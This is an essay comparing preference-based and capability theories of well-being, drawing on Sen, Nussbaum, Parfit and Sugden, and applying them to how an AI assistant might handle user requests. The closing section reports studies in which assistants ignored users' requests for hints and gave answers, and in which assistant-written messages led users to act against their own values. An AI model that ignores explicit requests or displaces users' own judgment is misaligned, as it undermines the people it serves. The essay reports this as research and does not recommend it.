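People can also judge their own lives correctly while misjudging what others owe them. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* calls a preference "well-being adaptive" if it is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own interests, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what the person is entitled to. The neighbour who soon accepted losing the use of his legs may be right that his life is going well. The council can still set his contentment aside when deciding where to build the ramp, without calling him irrational.

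This may not satisfy everyone who disagrees with the list. Terlazzo distinguishes two ways for a state to disrespect people. It can force them to live by its idea of the good, or it can leave them free but refuse to recognize their preferences as valuable. Nussbaum avoids the first by offering people opportunities they can decline. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences still leads to the second. Nobody would make Elena have the operation, but she could reasonably resent an official list that described her as missing part of a decent human life.

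### How far people adapt

Researchers have mostly studied adaptation by asking people how satisfied they are. Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty waves of a German survey that questions the same people repeatedly. Their results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but they found little sign that men get used to unemployment. Poverty looks more like unemployment. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) studied almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied with life when they were poor, and less satisfied still the deeper their poverty, with little evidence that they recovered while it lasted. *People do not adapt* (2020) found no evidence of adaptation to changes in income, using German data from 1984 to 2015 and British data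 from 1996 to 2017.

Ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey give a more mixed picture. They make it possible to compare people who have the same income now but had different incomes over the previous one to nine years. Over the longer periods, people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied with their finances than people whose incomes had stayed the same, while those whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. People seem to get used to gains more than to losses. (Over a single year, even people whose incomes had risen were less satisfied than those on a steady income, so income is a poor guide to satisfaction.)

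The difference between gains and losses matters for Sen's argument. People who become poor apparently continue to mind, so their complaints would show up in surveys. But people who had been on the same income for years were more satisfied than people whose income had fallen to that level. Sen would expect this if people who have never had more learn to accept less, though people whose incomes have fallen may also have larger bills to pay.

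All of these results concern how people feel, and a person can feel satisfied while still preferring something better. Barr and Clark's *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?* (2010) comes closer to preferences by studying what poor people think is necessary to get by and to live well. People with higher incomes, or with better-off people around them, thought more income was necessary, and people with more education thought more education was. This looks like adaptation, although people who value education may also stay at school longer. But people thought more health was necessary to get by when more of the people around them were ill or disabled. Living near illness may teach people how much harm it does, at least when they can recognize it as illness.

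Sen's comparison of two Indian states suggests that informed or idealized preferences often can't capture what capabilities add. People in Kerala live longer and are more literate than people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, yet they report more illness. A government that assigned doctors based on reported illness would therefore send them to Kerala. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) finds that reported illness has stayed well above the national average in Kerala and far below it in Bihar, even though surveys have defined ill health in different ways. Richer Indians also tend to report more illness than poorer ones, according to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, although poorer Indians have higher death rates.

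But people who report little illness don't necessarily want less health. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared what people said about their health with diagnostic tests on the same people. The self-reports greatly understated both hypertension and lung disease. A man who doesn't know that his blood pressure is high may never have had it measured, which doesn't mean he has lowered his ambitions. Part of the gap between the states may also be real, because people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases.

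The comparison of Bihar and Kerala therefore gives Sen a good argument against relying on what people report. It is a much weaker argument against informed preferences, because a blood pressure test and a doctor's explanation might be enough to change what the man in Bihar says he needs.

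## Whose good, and which goals, a preference account covers

The man in Bihar presumably wants lower blood pressure for his own sake. He may also want his niece to pass her exams, a cricket team to win and the local river to be clean in a hundred years. Better information about his health won't remove these preferences, and it isn't obvious that satisfying them would make his life go better. A preference theory may therefore count things unrelated to a person's good, as well as leave out part of that good.

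### The stranger on the train

The standard example comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984). As *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) retells it, someone talks to a stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger's illness cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without the other passenger ever hearing about it. It is hard to believe that the recovery made that passenger better off.

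Von Kriegstein (2018) writes in *Scales for Scope* that the things people can have favourable attitudes towards seem to range much more widely than the things that affect their well-being. Philosophers call this the scope problem. For example, someone might even want the number of atoms in the universe to be prime.

Idealizing the preferences doesn't help, because the passenger has made no mistake. Better information might even make the problem worse, since a person who vividly understood how others suffer would probably want many more strangers to recover.

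Preferences can also concern what happens after a person dies. Suppose a botanist plants a wood and wants it to stand for two hundred years, but a developer cuts it down fifty years after her death. On an unrestricted theory, which counts every preference, this makes her life go worse. Parfit thinks desire theorists should accept that events after a person's death can benefit or harm that person. Some desire theorists also accept that the stranger's recovery benefits the passenger, though perhaps only slightly.

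### Giving something up

Carmen leaves her job to look after her brother, who has had a stroke. Suppose we could score how well each choice satisfies her preferences. Caring for him scores 10 on her preferences about him and 3 on her preferences about her own life, for a total of 13. Staying at work would score 3 and 8, for a total of 11. An unrestricted theory, which counts all her preferences, therefore implies that leaving her job was better for her. If we count only her preferences about her own life, leaving was worse for her, because it scores 3 rather than 8.

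The philosopher Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that an unrestricted theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. To sacrifice herself, Carmen must act voluntarily, expect to lose by it, and have an alternative that would be better for her. But if she knows the facts and acts freely, she does what she most prefers overall. If her good consists in satisfying those preferences, no alternative could be better for her.

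A preference theorist can reply that people's preferences change. Carmen might satisfy her strongest preferences at forty-five at the expense of those she will have at sixty, and be worse off overall. The theory can then allow for some self-sacrifice, but only if she comes to want something else. If she never regrets her choice, the theory still implies that she gave up nothing on balance, even though she would be right to say she gave up a great deal.

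### Only one's own life

An obvious repair is to count only preferences about a person's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. It excludes the stranger's recovery. It also implies that if a father in exile can't contact his children and an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge, this isn't bad for him. If their lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, it is bad for him, since he wanted to be a successful parent. Many parents would reject what the theory implies about the avalanche.

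It is also hard to say which preferences are about one's own life. The passenger could want to live a life in which the stranger recovers, instead of just wanting the stranger to recover. Parfit replies that this wish isn't really about the passenger's life. Nothing happens to Confucius when Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, even though it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut.

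Overvold proposed a more exact test. A preference counts only if the outcome could not occur at a given time unless the person existed then. The passenger's wish for the stranger to recover doesn't count, because the stranger can recover whether or not the passenger exists. Carmen can't finish a building unless she exists, so her wish to finish one counts. The test also excludes the botanist's preference about the wood, and any other preference about what happens after the person's own death.

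However, Carmen wants to look after her brother herself, and she can't do that without existing either. So this preference passes the test, and if it is strong enough, she again doesn't count as making a sacrifice.

Another repair uses an ideal adviser, Carmen-Plus. She presumably loves the same brother, so she might want Carmen to stay with him for his sake. The theorist therefore has to ask what Carmen-Plus would want for Carmen's *own* sake. This gives sensible answers, such as keeping her job or at least getting some sleep. But wanting something for Carmen's own sake seems to mean wanting it because it is good for her, and the theory was supposed to explain what being good for her is. The repair also assumes that the adviser cares about the person she advises. If Meena-Plus thinks as little of herself as Meena does, she may want very little for Meena's own sake.

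Some desire theorists would count only what a person finds appealing and ignore what merely moves them to act. This restriction handles Carmen's case if she gets up at three every morning out of duty. It may not handle the case of the passenger, who may find the thought of the stranger's recovery very appealing. It would also undo Baber's defence of preferences, which depends on counting Jayamma's preference for the moulding job even though she feels no desire for it.

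### Four questions about Carmen

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen looks at people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and holds that neither can subsume the other. He doesn't try to fit everything people care about into their well-being. We treat Carmen as a beneficiary, someone whose interests others should take into account, when we consider her well-being, and as "a doer and a judge" when we consider her agency (Sen, quoted in Bellido Flores 2024, *Las nociones de agencia, bienestar y libertad*).

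For both well-being and agency, we can ask what Carmen achieves and what she is free to achieve. Her *well-being freedom* is her freedom to achieve things that make her own life go well. Her *agency freedom* is her freedom to achieve whatever goals she thinks important, including those that do not benefit her.

| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | She sleeps badly, has a sore back and rarely sees her friends, but she enjoys her brother's company | Her brother lives at home, as she wanted, and is learning to speak again |
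| **Freedom** | She could go back to work or take a holiday only if someone else looked after him | She can bring him home, choose his therapist and campaign for a stroke clinic |

Sen doesn't think everything that happens to appeal to Carmen counts toward her agency. She has to assess her aims and obligations carefully, though the final judgment is largely hers.

Sen thinks the agency column doesn't fully cover a person's well-being, even though most people's goals include it. Carmen's case suggests why. If she doesn't care about her back as long as her brother is comfortable, a back injury will barely affect how far she achieves her goals. A council deciding which carers need a break should still take the injury into account.

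People's goals can also be a poor guide to what others owe them. In Scanlon's example, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Even so, he has a stronger claim to help with getting enough to eat than to help with the monument.

### The man in the river

Sen uses a rescue to show that agency freedom can rise while well-being falls. Suppose you are sitting by a river eating a sandwich while a man who can't swim is drowning hundreds of kilometres away. You can do nothing for him. If he were drowning in front of you instead, you could save him, and you value that more than finishing your lunch in peace, so your agency freedom would be greater. But your well-being would fall, because you would leave your lunch and jump into cold water to pull him out.

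In Sen's example, you leave your sandwich to save a drowning man. Sen allows that you may enjoy saving a life, but he supposes that, all things considered, you end up worse off than if you had finished your sandwich. Your well-being freedom also falls, because once you know that a man is drowning in front of you, you can no longer have a relaxed lunch, even if you don't try to save him.

You would presumably prefer that the man fall in near you, where you can save him, than far away, where he will die. An unrestricted preference theory therefore implies that you are better off because he fell in near you, even though you end up cold, wet and hungry. Sen can say that you had good reason to welcome the chance to save him without saying that it was good for you.

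### Getting what one wants and doing it oneself

Sen also distinguishes two ways people can have a say over what happens. They have *effective power* if things turn out as they would choose, whoever brings this about, and *control* if they make and carry out the choices themselves. In an example that Bellido Flores describes, a writer leaves a text with a proof-reader, who makes the corrections the writer would have made. The proof-reader has control, but the writer still has effective power over the text. An assistant, human or AI, who settles someone's affairs exactly as that person would have chosen likewise leaves them with effective power but without control.

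People can also have control without power, since they can make every decision themselves and still fail. Carmen might run her brother's exercises every day without helping him walk. If a new drug then gets him walking, she achieves her goal, but not through her own efforts. Sen calls this *realized* agency success, and contrasts it with *instrumental* agency success, which requires the person to help bring about the result.

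Some people would willingly give up control. Bellido Flores considers smokers who want to quit but know they will smoke as long as they have the choice. If the government bans cigarettes, these smokers get what they wanted because they can no longer choose.

Critics have accused Sen of caring too much about control. G. A. Cohen thought Sen's talk of capability gave an "athletic" picture of people, in which they live well only through their own active efforts. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, replies that on Sen's view people can be free even when others act for them, as long as their own preferences are *decisive*. For example, doctors can respect an unconscious patient's liberty by withholding a treatment the patient would have refused, even if they think it would improve the chance of recovery.

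A person's preference is decisive only if they get what they prefer because they prefer it, and could have got the alternative if they had preferred that. Otherwise, Pettit argues, a prisoner could become free just by coming to prefer prison. He adds a condition that Sen doesn't state, that people's preferences must prevail without depending on the favour of someone more powerful.

Suppose Carmen prefers looking after her brother to going back to work, but nobody else would have cared for him if she had preferred work. Her preference is satisfied, but it doesn't determine what she does. If the council then offers to pay for a full-time carer and she declines, her days stay the same, but her preference now determines how she spends them. Indirect utility would not reflect this change because it depends only on the best option available to her.

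### Sorting Carmen's preferences

A preference theorist could try to rebuild Sen's table by sorting Carmen's preferences into groups. Her well-being would be measured by how far her self-regarding preferences are satisfied, such as her wish to sleep through the night. Her success in achieving her goals would be measured by also counting her other-regarding preferences, such as her wish for her brother to be comfortable. Her procedural preferences, about who decides and how, would show whether she values being in control.

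To measure Carmen's freedom, the theorist also has to ask what she would get if she preferred something else. Pettit shows how to do this in terms of preferences, and the answer doesn't depend on whether she cares about being free. In his 1987 lecture, Sen distinguishes how much freedom someone has from how important it is to their well-being, so a preference theorist can agree with him about the first and disagree about the second.

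Preferences can therefore supply something for every cell of the table, but deciding which preferences belong in which group is much harder. Carmen's wish to look after her brother herself concerns how she spends her days, how comfortable he is and who does the work, so it could go in any of the three groups. The theorist can ask whether she would hand him over to a nurse who would do everything just as well. If she would, she mainly cares about his comfort, and if not, doing it herself matters to her.

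This still doesn't tell us whether caring for her brother herself is good for her. She might refuse the nurse because she loves these years with him, or because she promised their mother and dreads every morning. Both reasons concern her own life, but only the first suggests that she benefits. Procedural preferences raise the same question. One person insists on voting because she enjoys having a say, and another because she thinks it is her duty. A theorist needs some idea of what benefits a person before sorting her preferences by whether satisfying them benefits her.

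The theorist could let Carmen say which things she does for herself and which for the person she looks after. Most carers can make this distinction, so nobody else has to decide what is good for them. But the theory then relies on Carmen's own idea of her well-being, which her circumstances may have shaped. One deferential wife might say that serving her husband is what she wants for herself, and another that she wants nothing for herself. The theory would imply that the first is doing very well, and would provide almost no basis for judging how the second is doing.

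A theorist could also stop measuring well-being and instead count all of Carmen's informed preferences when deciding how to help her. This avoids sorting her preferences, but the theorist can no longer say that she gave anything up for her brother, or explain why a sore back gives her a different claim on the council than an unfinished monument does.

Sen needs a prior idea of well-being too. Without one, he couldn't say that the rescuer ends up worse off, or decide whether looking after a brother counts toward Carmen's well-being, her agency or both. He judges well-being by the functionings a person achieves, so he has to say which functionings are valuable, and who decides.

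## Does the capability list itself rest on idealized endorsement?

Sen usually answers that the valuable functionings are those people have reason to value, and that people find out which these are by thinking and arguing. This sounds a lot like a theory of informed preferences. If a capability belongs on the list only because well-informed people would want it there, a preference theorist can say that capabilities add nothing to idealized preferences.

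### Sumner's dilemma

Sumner presses this point in *Utility and Capability* (2006) by asking what Sen means by valuing a functioning. If valuing is an attitude, it can adapt to hardship just as desires can. Meena may have come to value her small plate as well as want it, and Sen's reason for distrusting her desires would then apply to her values too. If valuing instead means recognizing that a functioning is worth having regardless of what anyone thinks of it, Meena can be wrong, but Sen then needs to explain what makes functionings worth having.

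Sumner concludes that the two kinds of theory converge and serve different purposes. A health ministry, for example, can't find out the informed preferences of forty million people, so it needs a list of things to measure, while someone choosing a career has little use for that list. But the theories might still disagree about some people, including Meena.

Sen replies that whether people have scrutinized a standard, on their own and in public discussion, matters much more than whether it is mental. He thinks they need other people for this because everyone judges from a particular position. The sun and the moon look the same size from the earth, and someone who never learned how far away they are could reasonably believe they are the same size. A rich man may also be sincerely wrong about what poor people lack.

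A defender of informed preferences can accept all this, because hearing from people in other positions is one way of becoming informed. The two views differ only when scrutiny fails to change someone's mind. Suppose Meena discusses her meals with her neighbours and, despite their objections, still thinks she should eat last. If Sen judges how well she is doing by her own scrutinized values, he has to agree with the preference theorist about her. If he judges by her neighbours' values, he can say that she is badly off, but he then gives them the power over her that Sugden feared.

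Some of Sen's readers think it is a mistake to demand a complete theory from him. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, argues that Sen often introduces a term only to show what a rival view leaves out. For example, if hearing about torture makes you feel sick, Sen calls this sympathy. If hearing about it leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act, he calls this commitment. He never defines commitment much more precisely, but the contrast is enough to show that people don't always choose what is best for themselves.

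In *Sen is not a capability theorist*, Baujard and Gilardone (2015) go further. The title comes from an interview in which Sen insisted that he wasn't one. They think he uses capability mainly to argue against utility, and leaves what should count to public reasoning. In one of his examples, three children want the same flute. One can play it, one has no other toys and one made it. Who should get it depends on whether we care most about utility, resources or effort, and capability isn't among the options.

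On this reading, Sen doesn't need to answer Sumner, because he isn't offering a theory of what makes a life good. But a society could then conclude, through reasoning, that lives should be judged by happiness, and Sen would have no list to overrule it. Anyone who wants to use capabilities to show what is missing from Meena's life needs a more definite view.

### Is Sen a perfectionist in disguise?

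Several critics suspect that Sen has a more definite view than he admits. They call him a perfectionist, meaning someone who thinks certain things are good for people even if they don't want them and wouldn't under any circumstances. Sen says he objects only to "one predetermined canonical list" that a theorist writes without public discussion, not to lists as such.

Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen relies on such a list anyway. Sen trusts people's values only after they have examined them critically, but he assumes from the start that such examination is valuable. He must therefore also assume the value of whatever people need to do it, which presumably includes schooling and freedom from intimidation. His approach also rules out other ways of deciding what to value, such as following a religious text, a tribal leader or one's grandmother.

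Sen could say that he only wants people to endorse their own desires on reflection, whatever those desires are, and he does refer to Frankfurt's second-order volitions. Jansson replies that the happy prisoner in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, who thinks the Romans are right to torture him, might well endorse his own desires. A test that the prisoner fails would have to depend on the conditions in which people form their values, and Jansson thinks such a test contains a view of how people should live. She adds that Sen could admit this without making his approach less attractive.

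Her argument moves too quickly from requiring scrutiny to treating it as part of a good life. A theorist could require scrutiny solely because unexamined values are less reliable evidence, and the same is true of the ability to revise one's preferences. If requiring scrutiny were enough to make someone a perfectionist, Harsanyi would be one too, since he discounts preferences that rest on careless thinking. Sen can't fully use this defence, though, because he counts the ability to revise one's preferences as part of freedom in itself, so the charge of perfectionism is fair to that extent.

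### How Nussbaum justifies her list

Nussbaum is more open about starting from a view of the good, but her reasons for it have changed. According to Terlazzo, she began with what she called Aristotelian essentialism, the view that human life has certain defining features. On this view, capabilities are good in themselves because they are part of what makes a life human. She later moved towards a justification that people could accept without sharing that view.

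In *Women and Human Development*, written during that change, Nussbaum begins with an intuition about what sort of life is worthy of human dignity. She then uses Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, which means comparing a theory with the moral judgments we are surest of and revising one or the other until they fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* gives her example of such a judgment, that rape damages human dignity. She thinks the capabilities approach explains this judgment better than any other ethical theory, though she regards the comparison with rival theories as unfinished. She also hopes for what Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons.

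Nussbaum rejects what she calls platonism, the view that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good. She thinks informed desire can show that a list has left something out. She wrote little about property in early versions of her list, partly because she taught in an American law school, where she kept hearing about property rights from people who opposed redistribution. But the women she met in India cared intensely about owning land in their own names. She decided that her thinking had been muddled and gave property a much more prominent place.

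Nussbaum also uses desire to judge whether a political agreement would last. Women who have learned to read, or to stand up to violent husbands, don't want to go back, and she says it isn't plausible that they would. Some women do return to traditional lives. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil, but she vehemently opposed compulsory veiling when a political lobby asked for her support. Nussbaum concludes that women who change their minds about how to live rarely want to take the choice away from others.

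This is useful evidence, but the fact that people don't go back doesn't always show that a change was good for them. Most heavy smokers, for example, find it hard to quit. The women's reluctance is more convincing because they can explain what literacy has done for them and seem glad to have it.

Nussbaum considers a more serious objection, that any government could justify itself by pointing to desires it had produced. She replies that culture doesn't shape people completely. She quotes the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who said that no argument can convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry. She thinks people's desires for food, health, security, mobility and the use of reason are similarly durable. Her reply is good for food but weaker for voting or taking part in politics, which people can apparently go without for centuries and not miss.

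### Whose desires count as informed?

Nussbaum counts only some existing desires when she justifies the list. A preference against having an item on it doesn't count if it comes from habit, but an equally habitual preference for having the item does. She also relies on discussions in which participants must be free from intimidation and treat one another as equals. She acknowledges that these requirements are closely related to the list. It is therefore not very surprising that people who meet them tend to agree with it.

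In *Reasoning about well-being*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar (2006) objects to Nussbaum's appeals to intuitions and informed desire because she thinks they give too much power to whoever holds the list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the criticism, people who already accept the list have the final authority to judge what everyone else says. If a village woman disagrees with an item, they can decide that her intuition is mistaken or her desire uninformed, and the method doesn't require them to ask whether they are wrong themselves. Jaggar finds this illiberal, and also neo-colonial when Western academics are judging poor women elsewhere.

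Nussbaum can point out that she changed her mind about property because Indian women disagreed with her. But her account of another item supports Jaggar. She added the capability to live in a fruitful relationship with animals and nature because Scandinavian participants in the project insisted that no life without it could be truly human. Some South Asian participants thought it was a romantic luxury when people were suffering. Nussbaum says their disagreement should make us less confident about the item, but she kept it.

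Jaggar would keep capabilities but suggests justifying them mainly through discussion, an approach philosophers call discourse ethics. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* develops a version of this approach. It would make it harder for a theorist to ignore objections, but someone still has to decide who may speak and what counts as intimidation. If Meena's husband and his mother do most of the talking, the discussion may well conclude that women need less food. To prevent this, the organizers have to insist that women speak as equals before the participants have agreed that women are equals.

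Nussbaum also thinks this kind of justification can get things backwards. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for example, would justify women's freedom from abuse as something they need in order to take part in politics. She replies that this is too indirect, because we are at least as sure that beating women is wrong as we are about the proper rules for political discussion. She seems right about that case, but her reply is weaker for items that reasonable people disagree about, such as the value of living with animals.

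### What endorsement does for the list

Both Sen and Nussbaum, then, care about what people would accept on reflection. Whether this makes them preference theorists depends on what the acceptance is supposed to do. It could play any of three roles:

- *Source*: the items on the list are good for people because people would endorse them on reflection.
- *Evidence*: the items are good for some other reason, and people's reflective endorsement helps us find out that they are.
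- *Permission*: a government may act on the list only if people could endorse it on reflection, whatever makes the items good.

Suppose people thought carefully about living with animals and nature, and most of them saw no value in it. The three views of endorsement have different implications here. If endorsement is the source of value, living this way would not be good for those people. If endorsement is evidence of value, we would have a reason to doubt that it was good for them, though other evidence might outweigh that reason. If endorsement gives permission, living this way might still be very good for them, but a government would not be entitled to put it in a constitution.

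Nussbaum says that the actual disagreement about this item should lower our confidence in it, and means that nobody can yet confidently propose it as part of an international agreement. She still strongly believes that it belongs on the list, which would make little sense if endorsement were the source of its value.

She comes closer to the preference theorist in one passage, where she says that desire is "partially constitutive" of the goodness of the capabilities "for political purposes". If the vast majority of people had never wanted them, we would lose an important political reason for securing them. But she adds that we might still have arguments for thinking them good for people, so desire is at most part of their political justification.

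Scanlon gives desire an even smaller role. He thinks it matters only because satisfying it may bring pleasure and because it can point us towards things that are good anyway. Nussbaum answers that people are active, striving beings, so their reaching out for something deserves some respect in itself. This is a reason to listen to them when choosing political principles, but it doesn't imply that something is good because they want it.

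Only a theorist who takes endorsement to be the source of value concedes that idealized preferences already capture what capabilities add. A theorist can treat endorsement as evidence or permission without conceding this, just as a court can rely on witnesses without thinking that their testimony made the events happen. But a theorist who relies on endorsement only as evidence has to say what it is evidence of. For Nussbaum, it is what a life with human dignity requires. Sen mostly leaves the question open, so Sumner's demand for an objective account still has some force against Sen.

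Even if endorsement is the source of value, the preference theorist still needs the stronger claim that something is good for a person only if that person would endorse it. Suppose nearly everyone in Meena's country would agree on reflection that eating properly is part of a good life, but Meena would not. If their agreement makes eating properly good for her, then her own informed preferences don't settle how well she is doing.

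## Where the standards tell an assistant to do different things

A preference theorist and a capability theorist can agree about nearly everyone and still disagree about Meena. Anyone designing an AI assistant will want to know how often a disagreement like this would change what the assistant does. Consider five requests:

- Emre, who is sixteen, asks for finished answers to his maths homework.
- Nadia asks for the single best hotel for a weekend in Lisbon and doesn't want to see alternatives.
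- Victor has thought about it carefully and is glad to let the assistant make most of his decisions, from what he eats to how he invests his savings.
- Rosa, the laundry worker, is now fifty and has stopped wanting more. She asks only for help getting through dull weeks.
- Carmen wants to cash in her pension to pay for her brother's speech therapy, and asks for help with the forms.

Sen, Nussbaum and Sugden wrote about how to judge people's lives and opportunities, so turning their standards into instructions for an assistant takes some interpretation. The table gives the reading that seems most natural.

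| Request | Actual preferences | Idealized preferences | Capabilities | Opportunity criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emre's homework | Give him the answers | Coach him, unless he would still want the answers if he knew what they cost him | Coach him | Offer answers and coaching, and let him pick |
| Nadia's hotel | Name one | Name the one she would pick if she knew them all | Name one, but tell her about others if the choice is important | Name one, and give her others if she asks |
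| Victor's decisions | Make them | Make them, and check now and then that he still agrees | Make them, but keep him in practice | Make them, as long as he can take them back |
| Rosa's dull weeks | Help her cope | Help her cope, and mention a way out if she would want to know | Help her cope, and keep ways out open even if she doesn't want them | Help her cope, and add options whether or not she wants them |
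| Carmen's pension | Fill in the forms | Explain the cost, then fill in the forms, if all her preferences count | Look for another way to pay, and protect her old age | Show her every way to pay, then fill in the forms |

### Finished homework

Pupils who get what Emre wants may learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher explained some maths, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints rather than answers.

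During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, who practised without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as the control group.

According to Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (2026), most pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer, and they felt they had learned as much as everyone else. The exam counted towards their grades, so they presumably wanted to do well, but they were mistaken about how to do that, much as Richard was mistaken about the salsa. The experiment is good evidence against giving pupils whatever they ask for, but not against informed preferences, because a pupil who knew the results would have a reason to ask for hints.

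GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, so some pupils may have done badly because they copied its mistakes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided this problem by giving the assistant the solutions. In their second experiment, 585 people did three easy fraction problems alone, then eleven more with or without GPT-5, then a final three alone. People given GPT-5 solved 71 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 77 per cent. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. These two groups had done about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

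The people in this experiment had less reason than Emre to want hints. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and presumably few of them joined an online study to learn fractions. Even if they had known about the effect, they might still have asked for answers. A capability theorist could still count the result as a small loss of ability, so the experiment gives some reason to distinguish capabilities from informed preferences. But a drop of six percentage points after a quarter of an hour may not last.

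AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later difference could be chance. Most AI users had it explain things. The few who only had it write for them handed in much better essays than students without access, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote without AI.

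Contractor and Reyes also asked the students how much AI had helped, or would have helped, on the later test. Students without access to AI guessed 25.5 points, and students with access guessed 3.0. This suggests that a single session with AI can correct a large mistake about it, as a defender of informed preferences would hope. The Turkish pupils judged AI's effect less accurately after four sessions than these students did after one.

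Students with a clear reason to learn make the same mistake outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* draws on millions of interactions with a commercial maths platform, where students can practise before retaking a college placement test. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that after ChatGPT appeared, students got more word problems right in unsupervised practice but did substantially worse on the same kinds of problems in a supervised test. They were practising to get into a higher-level course, so if chatbots explain the change, the students' requests worked against that goal.

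In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 66 per cent of 330 students wanted a tutor to give "some hints so I can continue thinking", and 55 per cent wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. Assistants don't always follow this preference. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's agency, with 500 simulated requests for each kind. Another model marked every reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. In the learning tests, the simulated user asked for guidance without the answer, but the typical reply explained the steps and then gave the answer. The average score was 33.5 per cent, and the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62 per cent.

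Those models are more than a year old, but *PersonaChatBench* (2026) finds a milder version of the same problem. All 20 assistants it tested with simulated students met requests for demonstrations better (86.6 out of 100 on average) than requests for hints (75.3). These results don't count against preferences of any kind, because the assistants failed to do what the user asked.

So the idealized and capability standards mostly agree about Emre. They disagree only if he knows all this, still can't do the maths and still doesn't want to learn it. Suppose he plans to be a chef and thinks he will never need algebra. A preference theorist who finds no mistake in this has to let the assistant give him the answers. Nussbaum's list includes basic mathematical training, so she has a reason to want the assistant to keep coaching him. Sen would ask whether Emre has reason to value algebra, and might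 agree with him that he doesn't.

Sugden would let Emre pick, and in practice it may be hard to do anything else. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) reports an experiment with programming students. In the group whose tutor knew their problem but answered with guiding questions, 7 of the 30 students (23 per cent) turned to another chatbot, compared with between 9 and 15 per cent in the other groups. The difference could be due to chance, but if Emre can get the answers from another chatbot in ten seconds, an assistant that refuses to give them doesn't stop him from getting them and may lose the chance to coach him.

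### One hotel and no list

The standards barely differ on Nadia's request. If she will stay in only one hotel, a list of ten has no more indirect utility for her than the best hotel on it. The opportunity criterion gives little reason to prefer the list, because if the assistant names one hotel, the other nine are still open to her and she can ask about them whenever she likes. She may also know that she finds long lists tiring. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites research in which longer lists made choosing feel harder, which cancelled the gain in satisfaction.

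It is hard for the assistant to know which hotel Nadia would pick. If she would give up a sea view for a quiet street, the assistant has to find that out, so one good question may help her more than a list. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with requests that left out crucial information. The average score for asking for it was only 24 per cent, though four of the newest models scored between 62 and 81 per cent. An assistant that guesses can fail Nadia even by her actual preferences, since she asked for the best hotel for her, not for the average tourist.

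The standards do differ when more is at stake. Suppose Nadia has early-stage cancer and asks for the single best treatment, but two treatments offer the same chance of survival with different side effects. A capability theorist will want her to know that she has a choice, because she can't use an option she has never heard of. A preference theorist will tell her only if she would want to know, and some patients wouldn't.

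### Handing over decisions

Victor finds decisions exhausting, thinks the assistant makes better ones than he does, and accepts that he will get out of practice. Most people who hand decisions to an assistant have probably thought about it much less.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used language models to look for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the assistant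 had written them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They also did so when there were signs that they had come to believe something false, but they gave a thumbs up less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values.

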